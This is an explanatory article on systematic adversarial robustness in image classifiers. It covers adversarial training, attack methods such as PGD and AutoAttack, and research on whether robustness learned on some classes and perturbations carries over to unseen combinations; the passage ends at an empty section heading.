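# Systematic adversarial robustness: does robustness carry over to new combinations of perturbations and classes?

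## What systematic adversarial robustness means

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes such as cat, ship or truck. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can cause errors, but engineers can train the classifier to withstand a chosen kind of change. Systematic adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand a kind of change on a class when both appeared in training but never together. A network with this ability, trained on altered pictures of trucks and unaltered pictures of cats, would also correctly classify pictures of cats altered in the same way.

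The concept of systematic adversarial robustness draws on two bodies of research that developed separately. Research on adversarial examples belongs to machine learning security, while research on systematic generalisation goes back to a 1980s dispute over whether neural networks could model the human mind.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. Often a person cannot see the change at all. Before anyone can measure resistance to such inputs they have to settle which changes the attacker may make. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, express this as a perturbation set S(x), which holds all the versions of an image x that ought to count as equivalent to it. The commonest choice is

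$$S(x) = \{\,x + \delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon\,\}$$

where δ is the change to the pixel values, the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of that change, and ε is the budget, the largest size the attacker may use.

Perturbations limited by the L2 norm and by the L-infinity norm are different types, although they overlap. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can shift every number by about 0.009, or change one number by 0.5 and leave the rest alone. An L-infinity budget of 0.031, also common on this dataset, permits a shift of 0.031 to every number at once,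 which has an L2 length of about 1.7, but rules out the single large change. Neither set of permitted perturbations therefore contains the other, though both include any change of up to 0.009 per number.

Some perturbation types are not defined by norms. A rotation is limited by its angle, and a rotation of a few degrees changes many pixel values by large amounts but leaves the picture recognisable. Common corruptions, such as blur or sensor noise, imitate the effects of cameras and weather, and the usual benchmarks include no search for the most damaging version. Wong and Kolter point out that many realistic changes are nearly impossible to write as equations. They trained a generative model on pairs of clean and altered images so that an attacker could search among plausible corruptions too.

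Two scores recur throughout this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and it is meaningless unless both are stated. The two scores can differ greatly. In *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) report that an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 has practically zero robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5.

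### Training against an attacker

The standard defence is adversarial training: generate adversarial examples against the current model while it trains, and train on those. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

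Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, (x, y) for an image and its correct label drawn from the data D, L for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and 𝒮 for the set of allowed changes δ. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, while the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters that keep the loss low even under that change. The formula is attractive because if the loss were small for every allowed change, no attack within the budget could succeed.

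Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice a short search stands in for it. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an L-infinity budget repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point near it. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and the attacker moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that increases it. If the result is outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest permitted image. The attacker then repeats the process from the new image. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes only one step. For an L2 budget, each step follows the rescaled gradient instead of its sign.

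Losch and colleagues use seven steps per image. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the parameter update that follows, so this kind of adversarial training takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. Full adversarial training, the usual baseline, attacks every class in the training set.

A short search may usually be good enough. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients will not do much better than PGD. These results are evidence about typical searches and do not rule out rare, worse examples that the search never reaches.

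It also leaves room for defences that only make the attack's search fail. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe how a network can be so confident in its answer that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with nothing to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, they divided the raw output scores by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, and the failing attack began to work. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, a third looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth uses no gradients and only queries the model's outputs. Across more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than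 the original papers had claimed in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test and do not claim that it is exhaustive. Its attacks work within norm budgets, so robustness to rotation or blur needs a separate test.

### Systematic generalisation

A model generalises systematically if it can handle new combinations of elements that each appeared separately in training. For example, a model that has learned to describe red cubes and blue spheres can then describe a blue cube, even though it has never seen that colour and shape together. A model that has stored "red cube" and "blue sphere" as indivisible items has no basis for describing a blue cube.

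The demand comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They observed that one does not find people who understand "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, can memorise any one entry without knowing any of the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that speakers are different because sentences have parts, which make much the same contribution wherever they occur. They held that thoughts must have parts in the same way, and concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network (the ancestor of today's neural networks), except perhaps as the hardware that runs a system of structured symbols.

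One can use the test without accepting the conclusion. Even people may not pass it perfectly. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) notes that human reasoning is often not fully systematic and treats systematicity as a matter of degree. Most later work on neural networks has in effect done the same.

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) made the test measurable in *Systematic Generalization*. Their images contain scattered letters and digits, and the model answers yes-or-no questions such as whether an A is left of a B. With 36 symbols and four spatial relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, training pairs each symbol on the left of the question with only one symbol on the right. This leaves 144 questions for training and 4,896 for testing, though every symbol still appears in training. Two general-purpose networks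 answered almost perfectly when training covered all the pairs, but in the hardest version they got about 14% and 35% of the new questions wrong. A network built from modules, connected in a tree that matched the question's structure, solved every version.

Other tests with colours and shapes give similar results. *CLEVR* (2016), a collection of computer-rendered blocks with questions about them, includes a condition in which training cubes come in four colours and training cylinders in the other four, and the test swaps the two sets of colours. The best model's accuracy on questions about the colour of these shapes fell from 85% to 51%. It had no such drop on spheres, which had all eight colours in both conditions. When the question concerned the material of the same cubes and cylinders, accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%. So one network can be nearly systematic about one attribute and badly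 unsystematic about another. Here it was badly unsystematic about colour, for which shape had been a reliable guide in training.

### Joining the two

Losch and colleagues apply the idea to attacks. They define a model as having systematic adversarial robustness if it generalises to "novel combinations of perturbations and classes that were separately encountered during training". Here, classes correspond to shapes and perturbations to colours. The term is closely related to "systematic robustness", which Omran and Schiele (2022) proposed in *Towards Systematic Robustness for Scalable Visual Recognition* for corruptions, rotations and similar shifts.

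Full adversarial training attacks every class, so good robust accuracy afterwards is compatible with two explanations. The network may have acquired a general resistance that applies to whatever it recognises, or it may have acquired resistance to attacks on cats, ships and trucks separately, like entries in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book. The definition of systematic adversarial robustness distinguishes these cases, which ordinary practice cannot do.

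If robustness is learned class by class, the trainer has to supply attacked images for every class of interest, as Losch and colleagues point out. Each class added later needs its own attacked examples for each perturbation type, and each set requires the computation described above. The work grows with the number of classes multiplied by the number of perturbation types. If robustness is systematic, the work might grow with something closer to their sum.

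Blur fits the analogy with coloured blocks because it is the same operation on a cat as on a truck, just as blue is the same colour on a cube as on a sphere. L2-bounded attacks fit it less well, because the attacker computes the perturbation afresh for each image against the current network. The pixel changes that make the network classify a cat as a dog need not resemble those that make it classify a truck as a car. Only the norm, the budget and the search method stay the same, so it is not obvious in advance what a network could learn from attacked trucks that would help with attacked cats.

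### A grid of classes and perturbations

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) uses a table with a row for each kind of object and a column for each camera viewpoint. A similar table can pair classes with adversarial perturbations. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 and three perturbation types give 30 cells. The network trains on the combinations in cells marked "train" but not on those in cells marked "test". It also trains on unmodified images of every class.

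| Class | L2-bounded change | Rotation | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| plane | test | train | train |
| car | train | test | train |
| bird | train | train | test |
| cat | test | train | train |
| deer | train | test | train |
| dog | train | train | test |
| frog | test | train | train |
| horse | train | test | train |
| ship | train | train | test |
| truck | test | train | train |

The network trains on twenty cells and is tested on ten, and every row and column appears in training. A sparser design could use only ten training cells, one per class, but results from Madan and colleagues suggest it would do worse. They kept the total number of training images fixed and varied how many combinations those images covered. With more combinations, accuracy fell on the combinations seen in training and rose substantially on the unseen ones. Training on 20 cells of the table with 1,500 images each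 should therefore prepare a network better for the held-out cells than training on ten with 3,000 each. Berlot-Attwell, Carrell and colleagues, in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, found much the same with coloured blocks. The gap between seen and unseen combinations levelled off as training data grew, and narrowed when the data covered more varied combinations. Neither study involved an attacker, so applying their results to adversarial robustness is an analogy.

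A sparse grid can also lead a network to learn a shortcut. If training applied blur only to horses, ships and trucks, blur would become evidence for those three classes. The network could then call a blurred cat a horse because of the blur. The models in *CLEVR* seem to have relied on the same kind of shortcut.

The score in a test cell should also be compared with the score in the same cell after training that included it, because robust accuracy varies by class. Under full adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.5, Losch and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 85% for cars and 41% for cats. A score of 40% in a held-out cat cell would therefore mean that almost all the robustness transferred, while the same score for cars would mean that less than half did.

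With the grid in place, four questions that the word "transfer" tends to run together come apart.

Suppose a network is trained to resist L2-bounded changes to nine classes but sees only unmodified images of the tenth, cats. Attacking cats with the same kind of change then tests whether robustness carries over to a class that was never attacked in training. This fits Losch and colleagues' definition because the class and the perturbation both appeared in training, but never together. They studied this case using a method they call subset adversarial training and found partial but clear transfer.

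The definition does not cover robustness to a perturbation that was never trained on. Suppose a network is trained on L2-bounded changes and rotations for all ten classes, then tested on blur. The empty part is now a whole column, and the perturbation itself is new, so the network could fail this test and still be perfectly systematic. The columns need to be chosen with care because L2 and L-infinity budgets overlap, as the arithmetic above showed, and a network trained on one has already trained on part of the other. A larger budget of the same type is an awkward intermediate case, since the type of change is familiar but the size is new.

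The table as printed illustrates a narrower question: whether robustness carries over to a held-out combination. The network was trained on cats altered by rotation and blur, and on six other classes altered by L2-bounded changes. Only the pairing of cats with L2-bounded changes is missing. This is the closest counterpart of the blue cube. It is easier in one way than the empty row, because the network was trained on some altered cats. Success on a held-out combination therefore does not show that robustness carries over to a class that was never attacked in training.

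Finally, the grid has no cells for inputs with several perturbations applied at once. Three types can combine in three pairs and one triple, which adds four columns and 40 cells. Counting different orders of application separately would add more, and order can matter because blurring an image after an L2-bounded attack smooths away part of the attack. Training against a "union" of perturbation types, which Wong and Kolter list among the established settings, does not include these combinations, because the attacker may choose any of the types for a given image but uses only one. A network could therefore withstand every attack in the original 30 cells and fail in the other 40. Evidence on this is likely to be thin because, as *An Analysis of Model Robustness* (2025) observes of the wider literature on changed inputs, most research has tested models under one kind of shift at a time.

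## The view that networks learn robustness one combination at a time

On this view, a network that withstands blur on trucks and on ships has learned two separate skills, and neither helps with a blurred cat. The network learns each combination of perturbation and class separately, like an entry in Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase book, so training on more combinations doesn't help with the ones left out. If the view is right, accuracy should collapse on held-out combinations, and the robustness of a class should depend on how much altered data the network saw for that class, not on how much it saw for others.

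Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from changes that no attacker chose, such as blur, rotation and camera angle. Applying the view to adversarial robustness is therefore an inference, and it is weaker for some perturbation types than for others.

### Leaving combinations out of training

Omran and Schiele argue that robust behaviour should transfer across familiar classes, because teaching robustness class by class does not scale. Omran had argued earlier, in a 2021 doctoral thesis, that designers of future datasets should aim for "combinatorial robustness". To test for it, the two researchers exclude chosen pairings of class and attribute from training. They create the pairings by sampling from large naturalistic datasets and altering the images synthetically, which keeps the images fairly realistic while letting the researchers control what the training data contains.

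Omran and Schiele tested a variety of models and training objectives on image corruptions, rotations and abstract depictions of objects, and concluded that these shifts are "perhaps harder to deal with than previous results would suggest". This wording does not rule out partial transfer. In a companion workshop paper, *Are We Viewing the Problem of Robust Generalisation Through the Appropriate Lens?* (2022), they recommend that researchers focus more on how a model behaves and less on the statistics of the training and test data.

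Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, ran a similar experiment and also looked inside the networks. They trained networks on normal and transformed images of some classes, but only normal images of the rest. They varied the number of transformed classes and tested twelve transformations, including blur, noise, colour changes and rotations of 90 and 180 degrees. The datasets were FaceScrub, which has over 50,000 photographs of 388 people for the network to identify, and ImageNet, which has about 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The transformations were severe. On FaceScrub, Zaidi and colleagues strengthened the blur until a network trained only on normal faces correctly identified fewer than 10% of the blurred ones.

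When only a few classes were transformed in training, the results look much as this view predicts. The networks classified transformed images of those classes almost perfectly and transformed images of the other classes badly. They mostly assigned transformed images of the other classes to the few classes that were transformed in training. This shortcut works during training because every transformed image there belongs to one of those few classes.

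As the number of transformed classes grew, accuracy on the never-transformed classes also rose, roughly linearly on FaceScrub and with diminishing returns on ImageNet. Zaidi and colleagues suggest that transfer is easier on FaceScrub because faces look more alike than ImageNet's classes do. Robustness to blur became nearly general once training covered enough classes. Rotation was the exception, with a gain of only a few percent, and robustness to it stayed largely limited to the classes rotated in training. Zaidi and colleagues think this may be because rotation rearranges the parts of an object, and feed-forward networks have difficulty relating parts that lie far apart.

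To find out what had changed inside the networks, they gave each artificial neuron a score h on each image:

$$h = 1 - \frac{|a - b|}{a + b}$$

Here a is the neuron's activity on the normal image and b is its activity on the transformed one. The score is 1 if the transformation leaves the activity unchanged, and 0 if the neuron responds to only one version. The neuron's invariance is its average score over the images that activate it. Some networks were highly robust on the classes transformed in training with almost no invariance, whereas robustness on the other classes rose with invariance. Two networks can therefore be equally robust on a trained combination even though only one has the invariance that helps on other combinations.

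### Classes with few examples

Critics of the view could reply that networks may be able to share robustness between classes, and failed here only because the shortcut let them infer the class from blur. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) largely ruled out this explanation in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*. They transformed every image of every class, so the transformation carried no information about the class, and varied how many images each class had.

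They started from Kuzushiji-49, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and made three versions of it. They rotated each image by a random angle from the full circle in the first, replaced the black background with a random shade of grey in the second, and thickened or thinned the strokes (dilation or erosion) in the third. They altered each image once and kept the result, so a class with five images gives the network only five angles.

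The class sizes followed a steep long-tailed distribution. The second-largest class had about a quarter as many images as the largest, the third-largest about a ninth, and so on, down to a minimum of five. The largest class had 4,828 of the 7,864 training images, more than 60%, and by this rule roughly twenty classes had only five. Zhou and colleagues built 30 such training sets for each version, randomly reassigning the sizes to the classes each time. A given character was therefore common in some sets and rare in others, which rules out the explanation that the rare characters were simply harder.

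They measured invariance by the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, or eKLD:

$$\mathrm{eKLD}(\hat{P}_w) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;x' \sim T(\cdot|x)}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{P}_w(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\hat{P}_w(\cdot|x')\big)\Big]$$

For an image x, the network with parameters w gives a probability for each of the 49 classes, written P̂_w(·|x). The image x′ is a randomly transformed version of x. The divergence D_KL compares the two sets of probabilities, p and q, by adding up p log(p/q) over the classes. It is zero when they are the same and grows as they differ more. If a rotation changes the probabilities of two classes from 90% and 10% to 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37. A network whose probabilities don't change under the transformation has an eKLD of zero. Zhou and colleagues calculated the eKLD separately for each class, on test images left out of training.

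For all three transformations, eKLD rose as classes got smaller. Training on thousands of rotated examples of the common characters did not make the network equally steady on the rare ones. Zhou and colleagues then sampled all the classes equally often in the later stages of training, a standard remedy for unbalanced data. This lowered eKLD, but it was still higher for the small classes. They point out that resampling repeats the same few images, which adds no new angles. A simpler network of a different design showed the same pattern.

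One objection remained. A small class has fewer transformations, but it also has fewer original characters, and a network might be unsteady on it for that reason alone. In a control experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same five originals' worth of material and enlarged the big classes only by adding more transformed copies of those five. The trend persisted. They attribute it largely to the variety of transformations that each class had in training, which is just what the phrase-book view would lead one to expect. (Their own response was to train a generative model that applies the transformations of the large classes to the small ones.)

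The result is strong evidence that sharing between classes is incomplete, but weaker evidence that it is absent. Zhou and colleagues compare small classes with large ones, so we can't tell how steady the small classes would have been without large classes to learn from. The rare characters may have gained a lot from the common ones and still have been less steady. In the control, the classes have equal numbers of original images, but the large classes still have far more training images, so some of the difference may come from frequency alone.

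### From random changes to chosen ones

eKLD is an average over random transformations, whereas robust accuracy counts an image as lost if the attack finds a single allowed change that works. For rotation, one can argue safely from the first to the second in one direction. If random rotations often change the network's answer on rare characters, an attacker who is free to pick the angle will succeed at least as often. The reverse does not hold. The resistance to blur that carried over in Zaidi and colleagues' networks might still give way to an attacker who searched for the most damaging blur.

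Uneven handling of rotated characters is only indirect evidence about norm-bounded attacks, such as L2-bounded changes to photographs. Zhou and colleagues fixed one transformation per image, but adversarial training recomputes the perturbation each time an image comes up, so even a class with five images gets new perturbations throughout training. That might narrow the gap between classes. But L2-bounded changes, unlike rotations, differ from image to image, so the network may have less to reuse. Only experiments with real attacks can settle which of these effects matters more.

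### Viewpoint, pose and scale

The category-viewpoint experiments of Madan and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the view. Their networks had to identify both an object and the camera's viewpoint, in datasets that included photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and computer-rendered street scenes with five car models. In a grid of categories and viewpoints, they held out one combination from every row and column. Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose with the number of other combinations in training. If networks learned each combination separately, training on more of the others would not help with the missing ones.

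The same experiments also show how easily a network can tie the two kinds of information together. Madan and colleagues compared a single network whose layers served both tasks with a pair of networks that had no layers in common. The single network did slightly better on combinations from training, but the pair did substantially better on the unseen ones. Their explanation is specialisation. To recognise a Ford Thunderbird from an unfamiliar side, a network needs neurons that respond more to the Thunderbird than to other cars (selectivity, S) and respond equally from every direction (invariance, I). They score such a neuron by the geometric mean,

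$$\Gamma = \sqrt{S \cdot I}$$

and treat neurons that track viewpoint and ignore the car model in the mirror-image way. Networks with higher scores did better on unseen combinations. A neuron cannot be selective for viewpoint and invariant to it at once, so the two tasks compete for the neurons of a shared network. An ordinary classifier has no such second task, because nobody asks it to name the perturbation. It has a reason to track the perturbation anyway if, as in Zaidi and colleagues' sparsest training sets, the perturbation helps to predict the class.

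Their networks had no pretraining, so a model that has already learned from millions of varied photographs might do better. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, tested eleven pretrained models, including CLIP, which learned from more than 400 million captioned images. They rendered 50 objects in each of 54 classes and varied the pose, size, position, background and lighting colour. They then fine-tuned each model (continued its training on the new task) on images in which one factor varied for 27 randomly chosen classes, while the other 27 classes appeared only in a standard setting.

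The classes without variation trailed the varied classes by 50 percentage points on average, and by 60 for pose. Only classes whose names were very close in meaning to the name of a varied class did better. Because models fine-tuned with no variation at all dropped by about 20 points on average, Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that partial variation is worse than none.

That comparison needs some care, because the 50 points are a difference between two groups of classes and the 20 points are a drop from standard to varied images, but the results for lighting colour still support the conclusion. Models fine-tuned without variation lost only about 3 points when the lighting changed and still classified roughly 80% of the images correctly, so training with varied lighting could have raised the 27 varied classes by about 20 points at most. Since the two groups ended up 50 points apart, the other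 classes must have lost about 30 points or more. The phrase-book account cannot explain this loss either. It predicts that classes trained without variation would gain no robustness, but here training on some classes damaged an ability that the models already had for others. The loss looks more like the result of the shortcut that Zaidi and colleagues found, with the models using unusual lighting as a sign of the varied classes.

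Eight of the eleven models form four pairs. The two models in each pair have the same design, but one was pretrained on ImageNet-1k (1.2 million images) and the other on ImageNet-21k (14 million). The table gives the size of each model's gap in percentage points, averaged over the five factors.

| Model | No variation in fine-tuning: 1k | No variation in fine-tuning: 21k | Half the classes varied: 1k | Half the classes varied: 21k |
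|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Mixer | 22.1 | 17.2 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.1 | 20.4 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| ViT | 16.6 | 15.6 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| iBot | 22.3 | 17.1 | 52.8 | 54.2 |
| Average | 20.3 | 17.6 | 50.6 | 50.7 |

More than ten times as much pretraining data made the models somewhat more robust overall but did not improve transfer between classes. CLIP, which had the most pretraining data, had one of the largest gaps between classes, at 54 points. However, these models all date from 2022 or earlier, and fine-tuning slightly increased their average sensitivity to the changes. The table is therefore poor evidence about much larger models that are not fine-tuned on such lopsided data.

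In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested several models that classify images with no further training, including CLIP and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. These models did well on simple datasets even when the data had shifted, so scale seems to help with plain shapes. Their performance fell significantly on more complex real-world datasets.

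### Even and uneven coverage

In the main part of their study, Jeon and colleagues compared 26 training methods and models on 168 pairs of training and test sets. In one condition, the training set leaves out most combinations. With simple shapes, for example, training might contain only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts, while the test contains every pairing of shape and colour. This is the sparsest possible grid, with one training cell per class. Adding further shifts, such as background colours that never appeared in training, usually made performance even worse, although easier shifts tended to add little to the effect of the hardest one.

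In their results, models that coped better with one kind of shift tended to cope better with the others. This seems to contradict the view that networks learn robustness one combination at a time. But the training sets differ from one shift to the next, so for most methods this compares separately trained networks. The finding shows that some training methods work well across shifts, but not that a single network that has learned to resist one change will resist another. The best methods overall were simple augmentations, which randomly distort or recolour the training images. These treat all classes alike, so they cover the combinations of perturbation and class evenly.

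*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) provides the most direct evidence against this view. They pasted cut-out photographs of 61 objects onto nature scenes and altered the objects with up to 18 types of transformation, including rotation, blur and hue changes. To measure invariance, they divided the distance between a network's internal representations of two versions of the same object by the average distance between its representations of any two images. In most cases, much of the invariance a network had learned carried over to tasks unlike those in training. They report similar trends on real-world datasets.

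The conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results is smaller than it looks. Each class in Speicher and colleagues' main datasets consists of a single photograph under many transformations, so the network has little to learn about a class except how to ignore the transformations. More importantly, all the training classes were transformed in the same ways and equally often, whereas in the experiments where transfer failed, some classes had many altered images and others had few or none. Together, the studies support a moderate version of the view, in which networks learn robustness class by class when the alterations are spread unevenly across the training classes, and learn something more general when they are spread evenly across many classes.

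Subset adversarial training attacks images from some classes and leaves the rest clean. The partial transfer that Losch and colleagues found already rules out the strictest version of the one-combination-at-a-time view for L2-bounded attacks, but the moderate version makes two further predictions about this kind of training. The network should do better on the never-attacked classes as the number of attacked classes grows. And if it has learned to treat an attack as a sign of the classes attacked in training, it should assign most attacked images of the other classes to those classes.

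## The view that robustness rests on features that classes share

Features that classes share may explain the partial transfer that Losch and colleagues found. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a network that learns to recognise wheels in attacked pictures of trucks may also recognise them in attacked pictures of cars. Robustness would then transfer to cars even if the network never trained on attacked pictures of them, and it would transfer most between classes that share the most features.

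### Robust and non-robust features

The idea builds on the account of adversarial examples that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues gave in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Take two classes with the labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even after the worst allowed change to every image:

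$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes that the attacker may make to x. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but fails this test. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds, because it rewards any feature that predicts the label. An attacker can then change x so that its non-robust features indicate the wrong class.

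To show that such features are real properties of the data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took each picture, say of a cat, picked a class at random, say ship, and made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network classified the picture as a ship. They then labelled it "ship". A person still sees a cat, and only the perturbation connects the picture with its new label. A new network trained on these pictures still classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the same method gave 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for training on the original data. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of ships.

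The perturbation might also have shifted some robust features slightly towards the new label. In another version, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels by a fixed rule instead of at random, so that all cats, for instance, received the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on the robust features in this training set would mislabel the test images, yet test accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet.

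They also ran the reverse experiment. They altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network's internal features for it matched those for a chosen training image, then gave the picture that image's label. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting pictures had substantial robust accuracy. The features available in the data can therefore make a network robust even if it is never trained on attacks.

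Robust and non-robust features are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained networks on data relabelled by a fixed rule and tested them on images rebuilt so that only robust features were informative. These networks should have scored below chance, but they scored 22–24% on nine-class ImageNet, where chance is 11%, and 11–14% on CIFAR-10, where it is 10%. Springer and colleagues conclude that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, classes that share a visible part probably also share the non-robust features that respond to pieces of it.

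### How protection could spread

Most image classifiers compute a set of features and then score each class with a weighted sum of them:

$$f(x)_i=\sum_{j} W[i,j]\;g_j(x)$$

The number g_j(x) is the strength of feature j in the image x, and W[i,j] is that feature's weight in the score of class i. The weights differ from class to class, but the features are the same for all classes.

Suppose a model is trained on attacked pictures of trucks, and the attacks succeed by shifting one fragile feature. Training can make the feature harder to shift, which may help every class that relies on it. It can also reduce the feature's weight in the truck score, which leaves the feature just as fragile for cats and dogs. Only the first change gives a clear reason to expect robustness to transfer to other classes.

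A theorem from Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, makes the argument precise. If the network assigns x to class y, no change δ within the budget can alter that answer as long as this holds for every such δ and every other class j:

$$d\cdot\|W_y-W_j\|_2\ <\ f(x)_y-f(x)_j$$

Here d is the distance the attack moves the features, which is the length of g(x + δ) − g(x), and W_y is the list of weights for class y. The right side is the lead of class y over class j before the attack, and the left side is the most that moving the features by d can reduce that lead. Measuring d requires no labels. If attacks on pictures of cats barely move the features, those pictures are safe whether or not training included attacks on cats.

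The theorem does not guarantee that features made steady on trucks will be steady on cats, and Zaidi and colleagues' results show that robustness can fail to carry over to other classes. Shared features make it more plausible that steadiness will carry over, because some of the neurons that respond to attacked trucks also respond to cars.

### Cross-class features during training

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measured how much networks rely on shared features. They call a feature cross-class if several classes share it, like the wheels of cars and trucks, and class-specific if it belongs to one class only. For an image x of class i, they list what each feature contributes to the score of that class:

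$$A_i(x)=\big(g_1(x)W[i,1],\ \dots,\ g_n(x)W[i,n]\big)$$

They average these lists over the attacked test images of each class and compare every pair of classes by cosine similarity, C[i,j]. This is 1 when two classes rely on the same features in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. The class attribution similarity (CAS) adds up the positive values:

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max\big(C[i,j],\,0\big)$$

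With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs, so a CAS of 25.6 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.28.

Wei and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data), attacking every class with L-infinity perturbations. The table gives the CAS and the robust accuracy on test images at epoch 10, at the most robust epoch ("best") and at epoch 200.

| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, epoch 200 | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, epoch 200 |
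|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

The late decline in robust accuracy is known as robust overfitting. The network continues to improve on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images, and at the same time it relies less on shared features. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. Wheels in a picture of a car also raise the score for trucks, which increases the loss because the usual labels mark the picture only as a car. Early in training, using wheels still helps because they rule out the other eight classes. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only cars have and by memorising the training images, neither of which helps as much on new images.

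Several other results fit this account. With a training budget of 2/255, which causes little robust overfitting, the CAS hardly changed between the best and last epochs. It also fell little when the network learned from a teacher network's graded answers, which can give an image of a car some score for "truck". In fast adversarial training, which uses one-step attacks to reduce computation, robust accuracy can suddenly collapse to almost zero. After such a collapse, the CAS was 2.1. The late decline in the use of shared features also appeared with L2 attacks, on two datasets with more classes, and in a vision transformer, a different network design.

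However, shared features cannot be the only source of robustness. In every row of the table, the network relied on shared features more at epoch 10 than at epoch 200, yet it was less robust. The CAS and robust accuracy were correlated in training runs where much else also changed, and nobody varied the CAS alone to see whether robust accuracy would change with it.

Wei and colleagues attacked every class during training, so their experiments do not test whether robustness transfers to classes that were never attacked, but they do suggest a way to test it. If shared features carry robustness between classes, training on attacked images of dogs should protect cats more than training on the same number of attacked images of trucks, and this protection should shrink as robust overfitting sets in. The moderate class-by-class view predicts neither effect, because its predictions depend on how many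 classes are attacked and how evenly training covers them.

### A model with three classes

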